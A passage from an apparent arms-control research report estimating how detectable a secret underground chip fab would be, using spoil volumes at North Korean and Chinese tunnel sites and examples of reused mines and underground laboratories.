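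Panghyon's suspected nuclear work would have needed very little of that space. Daily NK, a news outlet that covers North Korea, cites a 2016 US think tank assessment that the site was probably once used for research with 200 to 300 centrifuges. At the density of the early Fordow layout, 300 centrifuges would fit on about 75 m² of floor.

For other sites, Bogle marks the portals on a map, joins them with lines and calculates the area inside. Sonjesan, a site of unknown purpose with four entrances, shows why this area is weak evidence of how much was dug out. Its portals enclose 95,700 square metres, and Bogle estimated from the spoil piles that crews removed at least 100,000 cubic metres of rock. Removing 100,000 cubic metres from across the whole area would leave a room just over a metre high.

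With halls 5 metres high, 100,000 cubic metres would provide 20,000 m² of floor, about a fifth of the rectangle. If that volume is loose rock, the floor area would be about 13,000 m². Digging out the full rectangle at that height would have produced about 720,000 cubic metres of spoil. Crews may have carried some of the rock away, so the floor area could be larger, but the rectangle can't be used to estimate how much larger.

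The same problem affects the air bases, 21 of which have underground facilities by Bogle's count. At Nuchon, a 575-metre tunnel joins the two underground entrances, and he gives a minimum area of 18,450 m². That minimum implies an average width of 32 metres, which is generous given that the MiG-21, one of the jets stationed there, has a wingspan of only about 7 metres. At Taetan, his estimate is 19,000 m² if he draws a tunnel and 59,000 m² if he draws a rectangle.

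Bogle acknowledges these limits and notes that large facilities are not single caverns. His spoil figures are more useful for sizing a fab because they reflect rock that was actually removed. The table compares the available volumes with the middle fab estimates. The lower end of each range is the published figure divided by 1.5, which assumes the figure is for loose rock, because sources do not always specify whether a volume is for loose or intact rock.

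| Site and source | In-place volume | Compared with the pilot line | Compared with Dresden size | Compared with one Fab 18 phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumchang-ri, South Korean reports | 270,000–400,000 m³ | 1.9–2.9 times | 40–60% | 16–24% |
| Sonjesan, Bogle's minimum | 67,000–100,000 m³ | 50–70% | 10–15% | 4–6% |
| Taedonggang, two tunnels, Bogle's minimum | 27,000–40,000 m³ | 20–30% | 4–6% | about 2% |

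This comparison has only three figures, and it leaves out the largest factories because nobody has published a spoil volume for them. Still, a dig for a pilot line would not stand out much among these sites. A Dresden-sized fab would be bigger than any North Korean site with a published volume.

### Spoil that became a road or a hillside

Even the better method requires a spoil pile to measure, and the pile may not last. *Construction at Huichon* (Bogle, 2023) reports that work at Hagap, an unfinished complex that dates from 1991, resumed in 2016 after a long quiet period. Bogle's earlier posts show a large pile of rock in October 2016 that was not there in October 2013. By April 2019, the site had a finished road leading to a new vehicle entrance. An analyst with only the 2013 and 2019 images would have seen the new road but missed the pile.

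Hagap has been under intermittent construction for 32 years, and outsiders still don't know what it is for. The main theories are that it is a uranium enrichment plant or a protected national archive. Bogle leans towards the archive, partly because the site has no obvious security fence and is within a few kilometres of the gift exhibition at Myohyang-san.

Sonjesan also shows that the time since digging began can be a poor guide to how much has been dug. Crews opened a new excavation there in 2016, and by 2021 its spoil pile held about 6,300 cubic metres. Digging roughly 120 metres of tunnel 6 metres wide and high would produce that much spoil, and a crew advancing 100 metres a month could do it in about five weeks.

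Analysts overlooked tunnels around Yongbyon, one of the most closely watched places in North Korea. 38 North's *Underground Areas Identified at the Yongbyon Nuclear Facility* described two complexes there in 2019. The larger is across the river from the 5-megawatt reactor, and its spoil piles are visible in an image from April 2002. At the smaller complex, crews dug the first tunnel between April 2005 and April 2006 and added two more by 2010. The spoil piles became much less obvious over time, and vegetation completely camouflaged the smaller complex between 2013 and 2019.

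The larger complex may not have been a secret. Quinones described growing piles of rock across the same river, a few hundred metres from where an American team was handling the reactor's spent fuel. If the rock came from this complex, he published an account of the digging 21 years before 38 North identified the site. Intelligence agencies may also have known about both complexes.

In 2020, 38 North reported another tunnel in Bungang, the workers' district next to the nuclear centre. Crews had finished it in 2006. The hill is only about 24 metres high, too low to give a 20-metre fab stack useful cover. No power lines or ventilation systems were visible to suggest a purpose. An image from February 2020 showed undisturbed snow at the entrance, which is good evidence that few people were using the tunnel.

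### Recent images from the Kusong area

Analysts have also had to decide whether some reported tunnels exist. In 2025, CSIS's *Yongdok-tong Nuclear High Explosives Test Facility* examined three reported tunnel entrances at a weapons site near the city of Kusong. One looked more like a small quarry. Another seemed to lead to a short tunnel for storage or small tests, partly because there was little waste rock outside.

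A United Nations panel had said it believed there was an underground entrance at the remaining location, but CSIS found no waste piles, excavation equipment or secondary entrance in the available images from 2002 to 2025. A building also stood unusually close to the supposed entrance. CSIS did not conclude whether the entrance exists. It has no dated images of this spot between March 2002 and April 2010, and if there are no others, a crew could have dug a tunnel and removed the rock during that gap.

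Work on the surface has continued. Daily NK reports that an image from 18 April 2026 shows six new white structures at the site, probably for storing dangerous materials or housing instruments. The structures suggest that the test facility is still in use, but they don't show how large the underground space is.

Kumchang-ri shows little sign of having become a factory. Bogle wrote in 2025 that its grounds were maintained but traffic was sparse, with no obvious large power supply or water treatment plant. However, Albright and Faragasso (2026), in *North Korean Probable High Explosive Test Sites*, identify a probable test site for nuclear weapon components a kilometre from the tunnels. Officials from the region had told their institute that such a site existed, and the analysts then searched Google Earth until they found a candidate. The candidate was visible in a 2010 image, and another group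 had already labelled it a missile launch site.

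## Comparing a fab with Chinese underground missile bases

China has dug far more than North Korea. Its army has tunnelled into mountains for decades to shelter nuclear missiles, and the tunnels are often said to total about 5,000 kilometres. If that is right and they are 6 metres wide and high, crews have removed enough rock to make room for more than a thousand pilot lines. A verifier looking for one secret fab would have to tell it apart from the missile bases.

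### What the tunnels are for

China has long promised never to use nuclear weapons first, so its missiles have to survive an attack to be used in response. Crews can keep truck-mounted missiles inside a mountain and drive them out to fire. In an interview on WHQR (2011), an American public radio station, the host pointed out that Allied bombs had missed equipment that Serbian forces hid underground. His guest, Phillip Karber of Georgetown University, agreed and said the Chinese had spent a lot of time studying this.

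China doesn't publish plans of its missile bases, and there seems to be no public survey of their portals, but the trucks that carry its long-range missiles give some idea of the layout. They are a little over 3 metres wide, about 4 metres high and more than 15 metres long, so they need gentle bends and a tunnel roughly 6 metres wide. A fab's portal could be the same width. A missile base probably also has side chambers for missiles, supplies and crews, and at least two portals so that one bomb can't trap everything inside.

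### Where the 5,000 kilometres come from

Hsiao (2009), in *China's "Underground Great Wall" and Nuclear Deterrence*, traces the 5,000-kilometre figure to December 2009. That month *China Defense Daily*, an army newspaper, described tunnels that the Second Artillery Corps, then China's missile force, was building in the mountains of Hebei, the province around Beijing. Citing Chinese press reports, Hsiao gives the network's length as more than 3,107 miles, which is a conversion of the rounded 5,000 kilometres and no more precise. Far Eastern Potato (2011), a blog, dates the first public mention to a 2008 documentary on Chinese state television.

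It is unclear what the army counted. Hsiao and Far Eastern Potato both place the network in Hebei. A Wall Street Journal column, quoted by China Digital Times, gives 3,000 miles as the cumulative total the corps had built. Such a total could include tunnels the army no longer uses and passages too narrow for a missile.

The accounts also differ on timing. According to the column, crews dug half the total in the previous 15 years, or about 170 kilometres a year. Far Eastern Potato describes all 5,000 kilometres as a project that began in 1995, which would double the rate.

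The lower rate is physically possible. At the earlier pace of 100 metres a month, one crew digs 1.2 kilometres a year, so the army would have needed to work on about 140 tunnel faces at once. With tunnels 6 metres wide and high, the crews would have excavated 500,000 cubic metres a month. At DUNE's output per worker, this would take about 6,500 people, fewer than the tens of thousands of soldiers that Far Eastern Potato says were involved.

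But no outsider seems to have measured the total. The later accounts all appear to rely on the same Chinese announcements, so they aren't independent evidence. China's military also has a reason to exaggerate the total if it wants its enemies to believe its missiles would survive an attack.

### From tunnels to 3,000 warheads

Karber's project at Georgetown made the tunnels famous in the United States. *Georgetown students shed light on China's tunnel system for nuclear weapons* (Wan, 2011) describes a small group of students who had spent three years studying the tunnels. They searched thousands of pages of military writing and hundreds of hours of Chinese television, according to the foreword of the project's report (Karber, 2011).

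Karber used the tunnels to question estimates of China's nuclear stockpile. Public estimates at the time were 300 to 400 warheads, but he cited a figure of 2,350 for 1995, which he attributed to Chinese data. Tunnelling had doubled since then. He argued that if the missile force had grown with the tunnels, the public estimates could be too low by a factor of ten.

His best argument was his claim that Western analysts missed half of the Soviet stockpile, about 20,000 warheads, during the Cold War. He presented the work as a set of hypotheses to test, but the press remembered the conclusion, which the Belfer Center's *China's Underground Great Wall* summarises as 3,000 miles of tunnel that could host about 3,000 weapons.

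Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control researcher, attacked the inference in Arms Control Wonk's *Collected Thoughts on Phil Karber* (2011). "Nuclear weapons are not made with tunnel spoil," he wrote. They need fissile material, and China had only a limited amount of plutonium:

maximum number of warheads = plutonium produced ÷ plutonium per warhead

Leaked US government estimates put China's plutonium production at 1.7 to 2.8 tonnes. At 4 kilograms per warhead, the higher figure is enough for 700 warheads, which Lewis calls an extreme upper bound. Other public estimates went up to 5 tonnes, enough for 1,250. Making 3,000 warheads would have taken 12 tonnes.

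Lewis and his colleague Gregory Kulacki also traced the figure of 2,350. Karber's team had found it in Chinese blog posts, which repeated an essay that drew on a 1990s internet discussion. In that discussion a mathematics professor had summarised an article from a Hong Kong magazine and wrongly described its source as a leaked army document. Kulacki went to Hong Kong and found the article. Its numbers seem to come from a piece that an American, Bradley Hahn, published in 1986, so the figure was probably an American estimate rather than Chinese data.

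China could have dug the tunnels without having thousands of warheads. James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment argued in 2011 that a government as worried about attack as China's might well dig 3,000 miles of tunnel to protect a small force. Hui Zhang reached the same view in *The Defensive Nature of China's "Underground Great Wall"* and estimated the arsenal at a few hundred weapons.

Later estimates support the critics. Zhang (2026), in *China's Uranium Enrichment Expansion*, cites a Federation of American Scientists estimate of about 620 warheads in 2026. The Pentagon puts the stockpile in the low 600s through 2024, roughly triple its 2020 level. It expects more than 1,000 by 2030, which is still about a third of 3,000. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) notes that this forecast appears simply to extend the growth rate of 2019 to 2023.

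An analyst who inferred a secret fab's output from its spoil could make Karber's mistake. A cavern's volume limits how many chipmaking machines fit inside, but the state may be able to obtain far fewer.

### Converting tunnel length into rock

If a missile tunnel has the same cross-section as the fab's access tunnel, 6 metres wide and 6 metres high, each kilometre yields 36,000 cubic metres of rock, measured in place. That is about 25 percent of the middle estimate for a pilot line, 5 percent of the estimate for a Dresden-sized fab and 2 percent of the estimate for a Fab 18 phase.

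The table shows how much tunnel equals each fab in volume, and how the national total changes with the size of the tunnel.

| Width and height | Rock per kilometre | Rock in 5,000 km | Pilot line | Dresden size | One Fab 18 phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m | 16,000 m³ | 80 million m³ | 9 km | 41 km | 106 km |
| 6 m | 36,000 m³ | 180 million m³ | 4 km | 18 km | 47 km |
| 8 m | 64,000 m³ | 320 million m³ | 2 km | 10 km | 27 km |
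| 10 m | 100,000 m³ | 500 million m³ | 1.4 km | 7 km | 17 km |

Small errors in a tunnel's cross-section cause large errors in the estimated volume of rock. Increasing both width and height from 6 metres to 7 adds 36 percent. The largest tunnel in the table produces more than six times as much rock as the smallest, so a national total quoted without a width and height is a guess.

The national total is also a poor guide to the size of any single base. If 50 bases shared the 5,000 kilometres equally, each would have 100 kilometres of tunnel and 3.6 million cubic metres of space, about twice what a Fab 18 phase needs. If 500 bases shared it, each would have 10 kilometres and 360,000 cubic metres, enough for two or three pilot lines. There seems to be no public count that shows which number of bases is closer to the truth.

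### Project 816

One secret Chinese dig does have a published excavation volume. Project 816, in the Fuling district of Chongqing, was meant to make plutonium for nuclear weapons inside a mountain, but it never operated. China began building it in 1967 as part of the Third Front, a programme to move vital industry inland, out of reach of an attack.

Lin, a reporter for a Chongqing news site, puts the excavated volume at 1.51 million cubic metres. Smithsonian magazine's *Tour the World's Biggest Manmade Cave in China* gives 53 million cubic feet, and the South China Morning Post's *China rebrands cold war nuclear bunker as tourist attraction* compares the space to 600 Olympic swimming pools. Both convert to about 1.5 million cubic metres, so the three figures probably come from the same source.

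None of these sources specifies whether the figure is for rock in place or loose spoil. If it is for loose spoil, a bulking factor of 1.5 reduces the underground space to about 1 million cubic metres. Project 816 would then equal 7 pilot lines, or 11 if the figure is for rock in place. Either way, it is bigger than a Dresden-sized fab and 60 to 90 percent the size of a Fab 18 phase.

The complex has 18 chambers and more than 130 tunnels and shafts, with up to 200 metres of rock overhead. The main reactor hall is 79.6 metres high, according to China Bound's *816 Project* (2026). Chongqing Daily (2021) gives the total floor area as 104,000 m², so crews may have removed as much as 14.5 cubic metres of rock for each square metre of floor. The middle estimate for the fab is only about 5 cubic metres per square metre. The tall reactor hall must account for some of the difference, but the comparison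 suggests the fab estimate may be too low.

In *走进"816"重温时代记忆*, a newspaper feature with veterans' memories, Wang (2021) says more than 60,000 people worked on the project over 18 years. They dug around the clock in eight-hour shifts, with picks, shovels, explosives and rock drills that weighed over 50 kilograms. The 1.51 million cubic metres works out to about 7,400 a month over the 17 years from 1967 to June 1984, when the government stopped the project. That is close to DUNE's average. The digging itself was probably faster, because crews spent part of that time installing equipment.

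Sources differ on why the project ended. Wang attributes the decision to a more peaceful world, while *China's Historical Plutonium Production* cites delays in building underground. The delays are a reason to doubt the shortest fab schedules, although a modern crew would have much better machines.

The work was visible from close by. One engineer told Wang that workers' shacks covered the hillsides in the early years. The site originally had 19 portals, and Lin describes a 150-metre-high chimney that vented air and released smoke to screen the site from above. Even so, the plant stayed secret. The authorities removed the town from maps, and a local resident told The World of Chinese, for *The Nuclear Secret Under Chongqing's Mountains*, that he had known nothing about the plant.

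Foreign specialists knew of only two Chinese plutonium complexes. Podvig (2010) reports in *Project 816* that Project 816 did not become public until April 2010, when China opened it to tourists. China had declassified it seven or eight years earlier. Companies had been selling sharp satellite images for about a decade by 2010, but crews had stopped work long before, so there was no fresh digging for analysts to notice.

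This shows that a very large excavation could stay hidden from the public before commercial satellites. Governments may still have known about it, because American spy satellites photographed China throughout the period. The Federation of American Scientists' *Elusive Chinese Submarine Cave* describes a similar case, an underground naval base that had existed for nearly three decades before the public could see it in commercial images, though people outside government had already heard rumours of it.

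### How soon outsiders notice new sites

Public analysts now find some Chinese projects within months of the start of construction. In January 2025, news organisations reported a large military construction site about 30 kilometres southwest of Beijing. Work there had probably begun in mid-2024. Construction Briefing (2025) puts its area at 6 square kilometres and quotes a former US intelligence official who expects a command centre with partly buried bunkers. Renny Babiarz, a former government imagery analyst, counted at least 100 cranes, according to DefenseMirror's *China Building New Military Command Center*.

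The Beijing site was easy to notice because crews were digging open pits near the capital. Even so, Babiarz saw only signs of what may be several underground facilities, possibly linked by passageways. The Tribune quotes him as saying a fuller assessment needed more information.

Sites in remote valleys have taken longer. In February 2026 The Jerusalem Post relayed a New York Times report on two nuclear weapons sites in Sichuan, Zitong and Pingtong, which date from the Third Front and have grown since about 2019. Zitong has new bunkers, earth ramparts and a building complex full of pipes, and some experts think its workers test high explosives. Pingtong, which some experts think makes plutonium cores for warheads, has a double fence and a 360-foot (110-metre) ventilation stack. WLRN (2026) credits Babiarz with finding the new facility at Zitong.

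Those clues are all surface works, not spoil. Nuclear-news' *Revealed* (2026) summarises a Telegraph investigation that also relied on surface works, including a new support town at a site believed to make plutonium cores. The town had apartment blocks, an athletics field and a depot for the buses that carry staff to work. A secret fab would need engineers and technicians for years, so housing that keeps growing after the digging stops could be a useful clue.

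Analysts can miss new work even at a base they already know. InternetUA (2026) reports on a study by Eli Tirk of the China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US Air Force research centre. In July 2026, Tirk found a new type of missile launcher at Jilantai, a known training ground, but images showed that the main structures were nearly complete by December 2022. He estimated their depth at 6.4 to 11.8 metres, a nearly twofold range even for shallow pits.

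*China to operate two more large enrichment plants* (Zhang, 2026) gives another example, a uranium enrichment plant at Lanzhou. Satellite images show that crews started building it around October 2024 and apparently finished in February 2026. Zhang described it publicly that September. The plant is above ground, at a site where China already enriches uranium.

The last column of the table subtracts each delay from the 44 months estimated for digging and fitting out a pilot line.

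| Site | Work began | Public report | Delay | Time left before a pilot line would run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing complex | Mid-2024 | January 2025 | About 7 months | 37 months |
| Lanzhou plant | October 2024 | September 2026 | 23 months | 21 months |
| Jilantai launchers | Late 2022 | July 2026 | About 43 months | About 1 month |
| Zitong and Pingtong expansion | About 2019 | February 2026 | About 7 years | None |

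These delays are probably longer than a well-funded verifier's would be. An analyst may notice a site long before writing about it, and intelligence agencies have more images and staff. But the table includes only sites that somebody found.

Government publications don't reliably fill the gap. Karber's report says the United States had tracked Chinese tunnel construction for years, yet Far Eastern Potato found only one brief mention of the tunnel network in the Pentagon's 2011 report on China's military. *The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report* (Korda, 2026) found that the nuclear section of the December 2025 edition was noticeably shorter than in earlier editions because the Pentagon now concentrates on new information.

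Cover stories don't always last. Chinese state media described the country's new missile silo fields as wind farms until 2024, according to WLRN, but outside researchers had recognised the silos in satellite images three years earlier. *China is building launch pads near its nuclear missile silos* (Torode, Chen and Kawoosa, 2026) uses images to track a growing network of military sites around them. Silos are easier to identify than tunnels because each silo has a hatch at the surface and a wide road for the missile truck.

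### Whether a fab would stand out from ordinary digging

The volume of rock excavated for a secret fab would not stand out among China's civilian projects. The country had about 30,000 kilometres of road tunnel by the end of 2023, six times the reported length of the missile tunnels, and had added more than 3,000 kilometres in a year. If the new tunnels' excavated cross-section averaged 80 square metres, that year's tunnelling produced around 240 million cubic metres of rock, as much as digging out 140 Fab 18 phases or 1,700 pilot lines would. Railways, mines and dams add more, and the Baihetan hydropower station alone took about 25 million cubic metres of underground digging.

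Even minor works can leave a large spoil heap. A form from the Chongqing High-tech Zone describes a temporary spoil ground for a road extension and other local roadworks. It covers 193,010 m², and trucks will fill it over 24 months. If the fill is as deep as in an average spoil area on the Ganzhou-Shenzhen railway, the site will hold about 1.7 million cubic metres of loose material, eight times the spoil from a pilot line. Filling it on schedule would take about 150 truckloads a day.

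However, an analyst can examine satellite images one valley at a time instead of looking for a fab in national excavation totals. The surroundings usually show what a civilian excavation is for.

Civilian projects also leave paperwork. The Chongqing form lists the spoil ground's coordinates, area, project code and filling period, along with the road it serves. A verifier with access to such records could compare them with new bare patches in satellite images and set aside the patches that match. An agreement could require China to supply these records. A permit wouldn't prove where every truckload came from, but a large spoil heap in a remote valley without a permit would justify a closer look.

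Military digs would still have to be ruled out, because armies don't publish permits for missile bases. If the Chinese army still digs 170 kilometres of tunnel a year, and each new site has 5 kilometres of tunnel 6 metres wide and high, it would start about 34 sites a year. Each would produce 180,000 cubic metres of rock, slightly more than a pilot line would. Over the 44 months it takes to build a pilot line, the army would start roughly 125 sites.

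On the same assumptions, a Fab 18 phase would produce as much rock as nine missile sites, so it would stand out even among military projects. A pilot line, however, would look like another missile base. To rule out a hidden pilot line, the verifier would have to ask for access to more than a hundred sites that the army built to protect its missiles, and China would have good reason to refuse even if none of them contained a fab.

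## Whether existing tunnels could be reused

The estimates so far assume that a secret fab is dug into an untouched mountain. But many states already have mines, bunkers, road tunnels and underground factories, and a builder who moved into one might produce little spoil. Iran claimed to have reused existing tunnels at Fordow, which is false if the nuclear archive is genuine. Whether a fab could reuse an existing space depends mostly on the shape of the space, because most tunnels are long and thin.

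### What an old space must offer

By the earlier estimates, a pilot line needs:

- a cleanroom floor of 4,600 m², plus up to three times as much again for service levels
- a height of 15 to 20 metres, if the builder stacks those levels
- halls up to 30 metres wide, although narrower ones would probably work
- a way in that is at least 3 metres wide and 3.4 metres high, for the crated tools
- dry, stable rock
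- about 77 cubic metres of fresh air a second, 8 megawatts of power and 2,400 cubic metres of water a day

Access is the easiest of these to find, since any tunnel built for trucks is big enough. A mine with only a vertical shaft is harder to reuse.

The condition of the rock is harder to judge from outside. SubTropolis is a business park in an old limestone mine under Kansas City. Miners cleared 55 million square feet there, but only 14 million are usable as industrial space, according to EDCKC's *Historical Building Highlight*. An analyst who assumed the whole mine was usable would overestimate the space by a factor of about four.

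### Widening a tunnel saves little rock

When a crew widens an old tunnel into a hall, the only rock it saves is the rock that is already gone:

share saved = cross-section of the old tunnel ÷ cross-section of the new hall

Enlarging an existing tunnel 10 metres wide and 8 metres high into a hall 20 metres wide and 20 metres high saves a fifth of the excavation. The tunnel's cross-section is 80 square metres and the hall's is 400, so the crew still has to remove 320 cubic metres for every metre of hall.

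| Old opening, width × height | Saved in a hall 20 × 20 m | Saved in a hall 30 × 20 m |
|---|---|---|
| 6 × 6 m, like a missile tunnel | 9% | 6% |
| 10 × 8 m | 20% | 13% |
| 14 × 14 m | 49% | 33% |
| 20 × 18 m | 90% | 60% |

These are upper limits, because the formula assumes that the old tunnel lies entirely inside the outline of the new hall. Crews may also have to break out old concrete, and earlier blasting has probably cracked the rock around the tunnel.

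For a pilot line, an existing access tunnel is more useful than an existing hall. Suppose the builder has a one-kilometre access tunnel and a 10-by-8-metre tunnel along the full 155 metres where the hall will go. The access tunnel saves 36,000 cubic metres of digging and the hall tunnel saves about 12,000, which cuts the spoil by about a third, from 138,000 cubic metres to 90,000. At 10,000 cubic metres a month, the digging time falls by more than half, from 20 months to nine, and the whole project takes 33 months instead of 44.

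Reusing existing tunnels would save a smaller share of the excavation for larger fabs. With the same access tunnel and a 10-by-8-metre tunnel along every hall, the builder would excavate 14 percent less rock for a Dresden-sized fab and 11 percent less for a Fab 18 phase.

### Leaving the tunnels narrow

A builder could also leave the tunnels as they are and lay the fab out along them. A 22,000 m² cleanroom in tunnels 10 metres wide needs 2.2 kilometres of tunnel. If the tunnels are 8 metres high, a cleanroom with a normal ceiling height leaves only 3.4 metres for the floors, fans and pipes, so most of the service levels have to go elsewhere. The table assumes that Intel's three support levels each take as much floor area as the cleanroom and go into neighbouring tunnels.

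| Tunnel width | Pilot line, cleanroom only | Pilot line, all levels | Dresden size, cleanroom only | Dresden size, all levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 m | 0.8 km | 3.1 km | 3.7 km | 14.7 km |
| 10 m | 0.5 km | 1.8 km | 2.2 km | 8.8 km |
| 14 m | 0.3 km | 1.3 km | 1.6 km | 6.3 km |
| 20 m | 0.2 km | 0.9 km | 1.1 km | 4.4 km |

A missile base with 5 kilometres of tunnel has enough length for a pilot line, but not for a Dresden-sized fab. There are good reasons to doubt that even the pilot line would work there. Its cleanroom would be a corridor almost 800 metres long, with air and chemicals arriving from other tunnels. A 6-metre ceiling is also lower than the 6.7 metres that NanoFab Reflection needed for its High NA scanner. Older machines might fit under it, but no fab of this shape seems to exist.

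Aircraft shelters are wider. If the 575-metre tunnel at North Korea's Nuchon air base were 15 metres wide, it would have 8,600 m² of floor, nearly twice the pilot line's cleanroom. But a MiG-21 is about 4 metres tall, so a shelter built for one can be far too low for a fab stack.

An underground factory should be a better match because it already has power, drains and workers whose traffic looks normal. Panghyon might be one, though outsiders don't know its floor area or height. China's Project 816 has enough height and volume, but it is now open to tourists.

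### Old access, new halls

DUNE is the best-documented example of reuse on this scale. Its builders used the former Homestake gold mine in South Dakota, which had operated for more than a century. Kiewit, one of the contractors, considers the mine's shafts, hoists, caverns and open pit well suited to the project. According to Fermilab, crews still had to blast out three new caverns.

The two detector caverns are each about 150 metres long, 20 metres wide and 27 metres high. Each has a volume of roughly 82,000 cubic metres, close to the 92,000 of the pilot line's main stack. The magazine Physics World reports that the third cavern, 190 metres long and 10 metres tall, is only for utilities. A builder who put a fab into a similar mine would probably have to dig just as much.

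The mine provided a way in and a place to put the rock, but both needed a lot of repair. Sanford Lab's *LBNF/DUNE pre-excavation work continues above and below ground* describes crews clearing 1,700 cubic yards (1,300 cubic metres) from two old rock chutes and adding nearly a thousand pieces of steel to the 1930s tower above the shaft. They also refitted a tramway tunnel and built foundations for 24 towers that would carry a conveyor over a highway. According to Sanford Lab, work at the site began in early 2019, about two years before crews started on the caverns. Restoring an old mine can therefore take as much time as the existing access saves.

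The tower and the conveyor stood in the open, visible to satellites. The rock went into the old open pit, where new spoil is harder to notice than on a bare hillside.

China's Jinping laboratory uses tunnels through a mountain in Sichuan. *The China Jinping Underground Laboratory and Its Early Science* (Cheng, Kang and colleagues, 2017) describes two road tunnels, each 17.5 kilometres long, that the builders of a hydropower station completed in 2008 to carry materials. *Letter of Intent* (2016), a proposal for a neutrino experiment there, lists one tunnel as 5 metres wide and 5.5 metres high, and the other as 6 metres wide and 6.5 metres high. Physicists opened the first laboratory near the middle of the tunnels in 2010, after a year of work. Its main hall is only 6.5 metres wide and high.

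The second laboratory is much larger. According to the *Community Report from the 2025 SNOLAB Future Projects Workshop* (2025), its builders started from two auxiliary tunnels that were due to be refilled and finished four halls in 2023, each 14 metres wide, 14 metres high and 130 metres long. The planned floor area was about 20,000 m² (*Double Beta Decay APPEC Committee Report*, 2019), nearly as much as the Dresden cleanroom. However, the four halls provide only about 7,300 m² of that and are a metre too low for even the compact fab design.

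Cheng and colleagues give the second laboratory's total volume as 300,000 cubic metres, about twice what a pilot line needs. The halls and two deep pits take up about 113,000 cubic metres, and most of the rest must be connecting tunnels, some of which may be old. A builder who splits a fab among several halls could also need more tunnel than the middle estimate includes.

The underground laboratory at Jinping makes it harder to rule out road tunnels as sites for a chip factory. A second portal on the far side of a mountain shows that the road is real, but a large hall can still branch off it, and the laboratory is almost 9 kilometres from either end. Digging the two road tunnels removed about 1.2 million cubic metres. Digging space for a pilot chip line at the same time would have added 12 percent to the spoil, less than the 15 percent error that an analyst should expect when measuring a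 pile.

Italy's Gran Sasso laboratory, which dates from the construction of a road tunnel in 1987, has halls closer in shape to a fab. They are 20 metres wide, 18 metres high and 100 metres long, according to *The second-phase development of the China JinPing underground Laboratory* (2014). Reusing halls like these would avoid most of the digging for a pilot line, but few road tunnels have them.

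### Mines and bunkers that needed little digging

The Lefdal mine in western Norway is the closest to a ready-made space for a fab. It was dug for the mineral olivine and has housed a data centre since May 2017, according to ABB, which supplied its power equipment. Baxtel's *Lefdal Underground Mine* describes an access road 1,300 metres long, 14 metres wide and 8.5 metres high, leading to six levels with 75 chambers. The chambers are about 100 metres long on average. Data Centre Solutions gives their height as 16 metres, a metre more than the compact fab needs.

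If each chamber is 15 metres wide, it has 1,500 m² of floor, and the 75 chambers together have 112,500 m², close to the 120,000 m² that Business Norway gives for the existing chambers. By floor area, the pilot line's cleanroom would then need about three chambers, the Dresden cleanroom 15, and a Fab 18 phase 39.

A compact fab would need hardly any new digging for its main stack. Crews would have to lower the floor by 4 metres to fit a 20-metre stack. For the pilot line, that means removing about 18,000 cubic metres, a fifth of the stack's volume. Reuse weakens the spoil method most in this case.

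Lefdal also has plenty of power. A new 132-kilovolt connection raised its supply from 20 to 80 megawatts in 2023, according to the technology news outlet Capacity (2023). That is ten times what the pilot line would draw. The transformers stand in halls deep inside the mountain, so satellite images would not show them. *Data mining* (2025), an article in the data centre trade publication DCD, says the site blends into the rock face.

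But a data centre is much easier to install than a fab. Lefdal's customers can rent separate halls and roll in finished racks, and they don't need a fab's chemical treatment or protection from vibration. So Lefdal is good evidence that an old mine can have enough space and power, but weak evidence that a fab would run there.

The rooms in a former NATO ammunition store at Rennesøy, also in Norway, are small for a chip factory. The site is now a data centre with about 23,000 m² of space, slightly more than the Dresden cleanroom, in six halls with two-storey buildings inside, according to Green Mountain's *SVG-Rennesøy*. Its largest single room is 1,550 m², a third of the pilot line's cleanroom. One hall with its tunnel infrastructure covers about 1,800 m², according to Digitalisation World's *Green Mountain expands its mountain hall data centre in Norway*. Six halls of that size come to 10,800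 m², so the 23,000 m² figure probably counts both storeys.

NATO built three of the halls at Green Mountain's data centre in 1964 and doubled the storage in 1994, according to Engineering News' *Connecting the world's greenest data centre*. Fitters later had to install the cooling pipes in confined spaces, but Green Mountain still turned one bare hall into a working 2.5-megawatt data hall in under nine months. An old bunker can therefore be converted between two annual inspections, although a fab would take much longer to fit out.

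Unlike a tunnel, the SubTropolis mine is very wide, but its low ceiling is a problem. *SubTropolis Webcam*, a page from the developer Hunt Midwest, describes square pillars 25 feet (7.6 metres) wide and 40 feet (12 metres) apart under a 16-foot (4.9-metre) ceiling. The mine is completely dry, and a tenant can move into up to a million square feet within 150 days.

The ceiling is just high enough for a normal cleanroom, with no space for fans above or a subfab below. Lowering the floor to make room for a 20-metre stack would save only 24 percent of the digging. It would also leave pillars more than two and a half times as tall as they are wide, which are much weaker than short ones. A more plausible layout puts all four levels of the pilot line side by side. They would take up 18,400 m², less than 2 percent of the usable space, and crews might not have to remove any rock. It is unclear whether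 a modern process could run under such a low ceiling.

### Two caves that were not conversions

Two well-known underground sites that seem to support reuse were in fact mostly or entirely newly excavated. The first is a data centre that the Chinese technology company Tencent built in Guizhou province. Deng reports in *Tencent builds giant bomb shelter in remote Chinese province Guizhou* that the site has more than 30,000 m² of tunnels in a 100-metre-high hill, behind five entrances about 15 metres high, each with two floors. DCD says the builders combined new excavation with natural caves.

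There seems to be no published figure for the volume of rock Tencent removed. If the tunnels are 15 metres high throughout, their volume is 225,000 cubic metres if the published area counts both floors, or 450,000 if it counts only the ground floor. Either volume is larger than the pilot line's. Guizhou has many natural caves, but Tencent still had to dig to get halls of a useful shape.

Tencent's engineers also dug large vertical shafts to carry off heat, according to the Guiyang government's *Gui'an data center wins Tien-yow Jeme Civil Engineering Prize* (2024). Xinhua's *China turns ancient caves into big data treasury* (2023) reports that plants covered the site by 2023 and that it looked like an ordinary hillside from a distance. An analyst who first looked then might have missed the digging, but nobody had to find the site because state television had broadcast its construction.

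The second is the Kansas City factory of Brunson Instrument, which makes precision measuring equipment. The company's founder dug his own cave between 1955 and 1960, though the company is often grouped with the tenants of the city's old mines. Passing streetcars and trucks had shaken his downtown building so much that workers did some delicate jobs in the middle of the night, according to Brunson Instrument Company's *How the Brunson Rock Pile Came to be*. In the cave, the company can hold tolerances of a few millionths of an inch, according to its page *Our History is Solving Problems… the Old-Fashioned Way*.

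This case is more like a fab than the others in one respect, because vibration matters in both. It provides little evidence about cleanrooms, chemicals or large flows of air.

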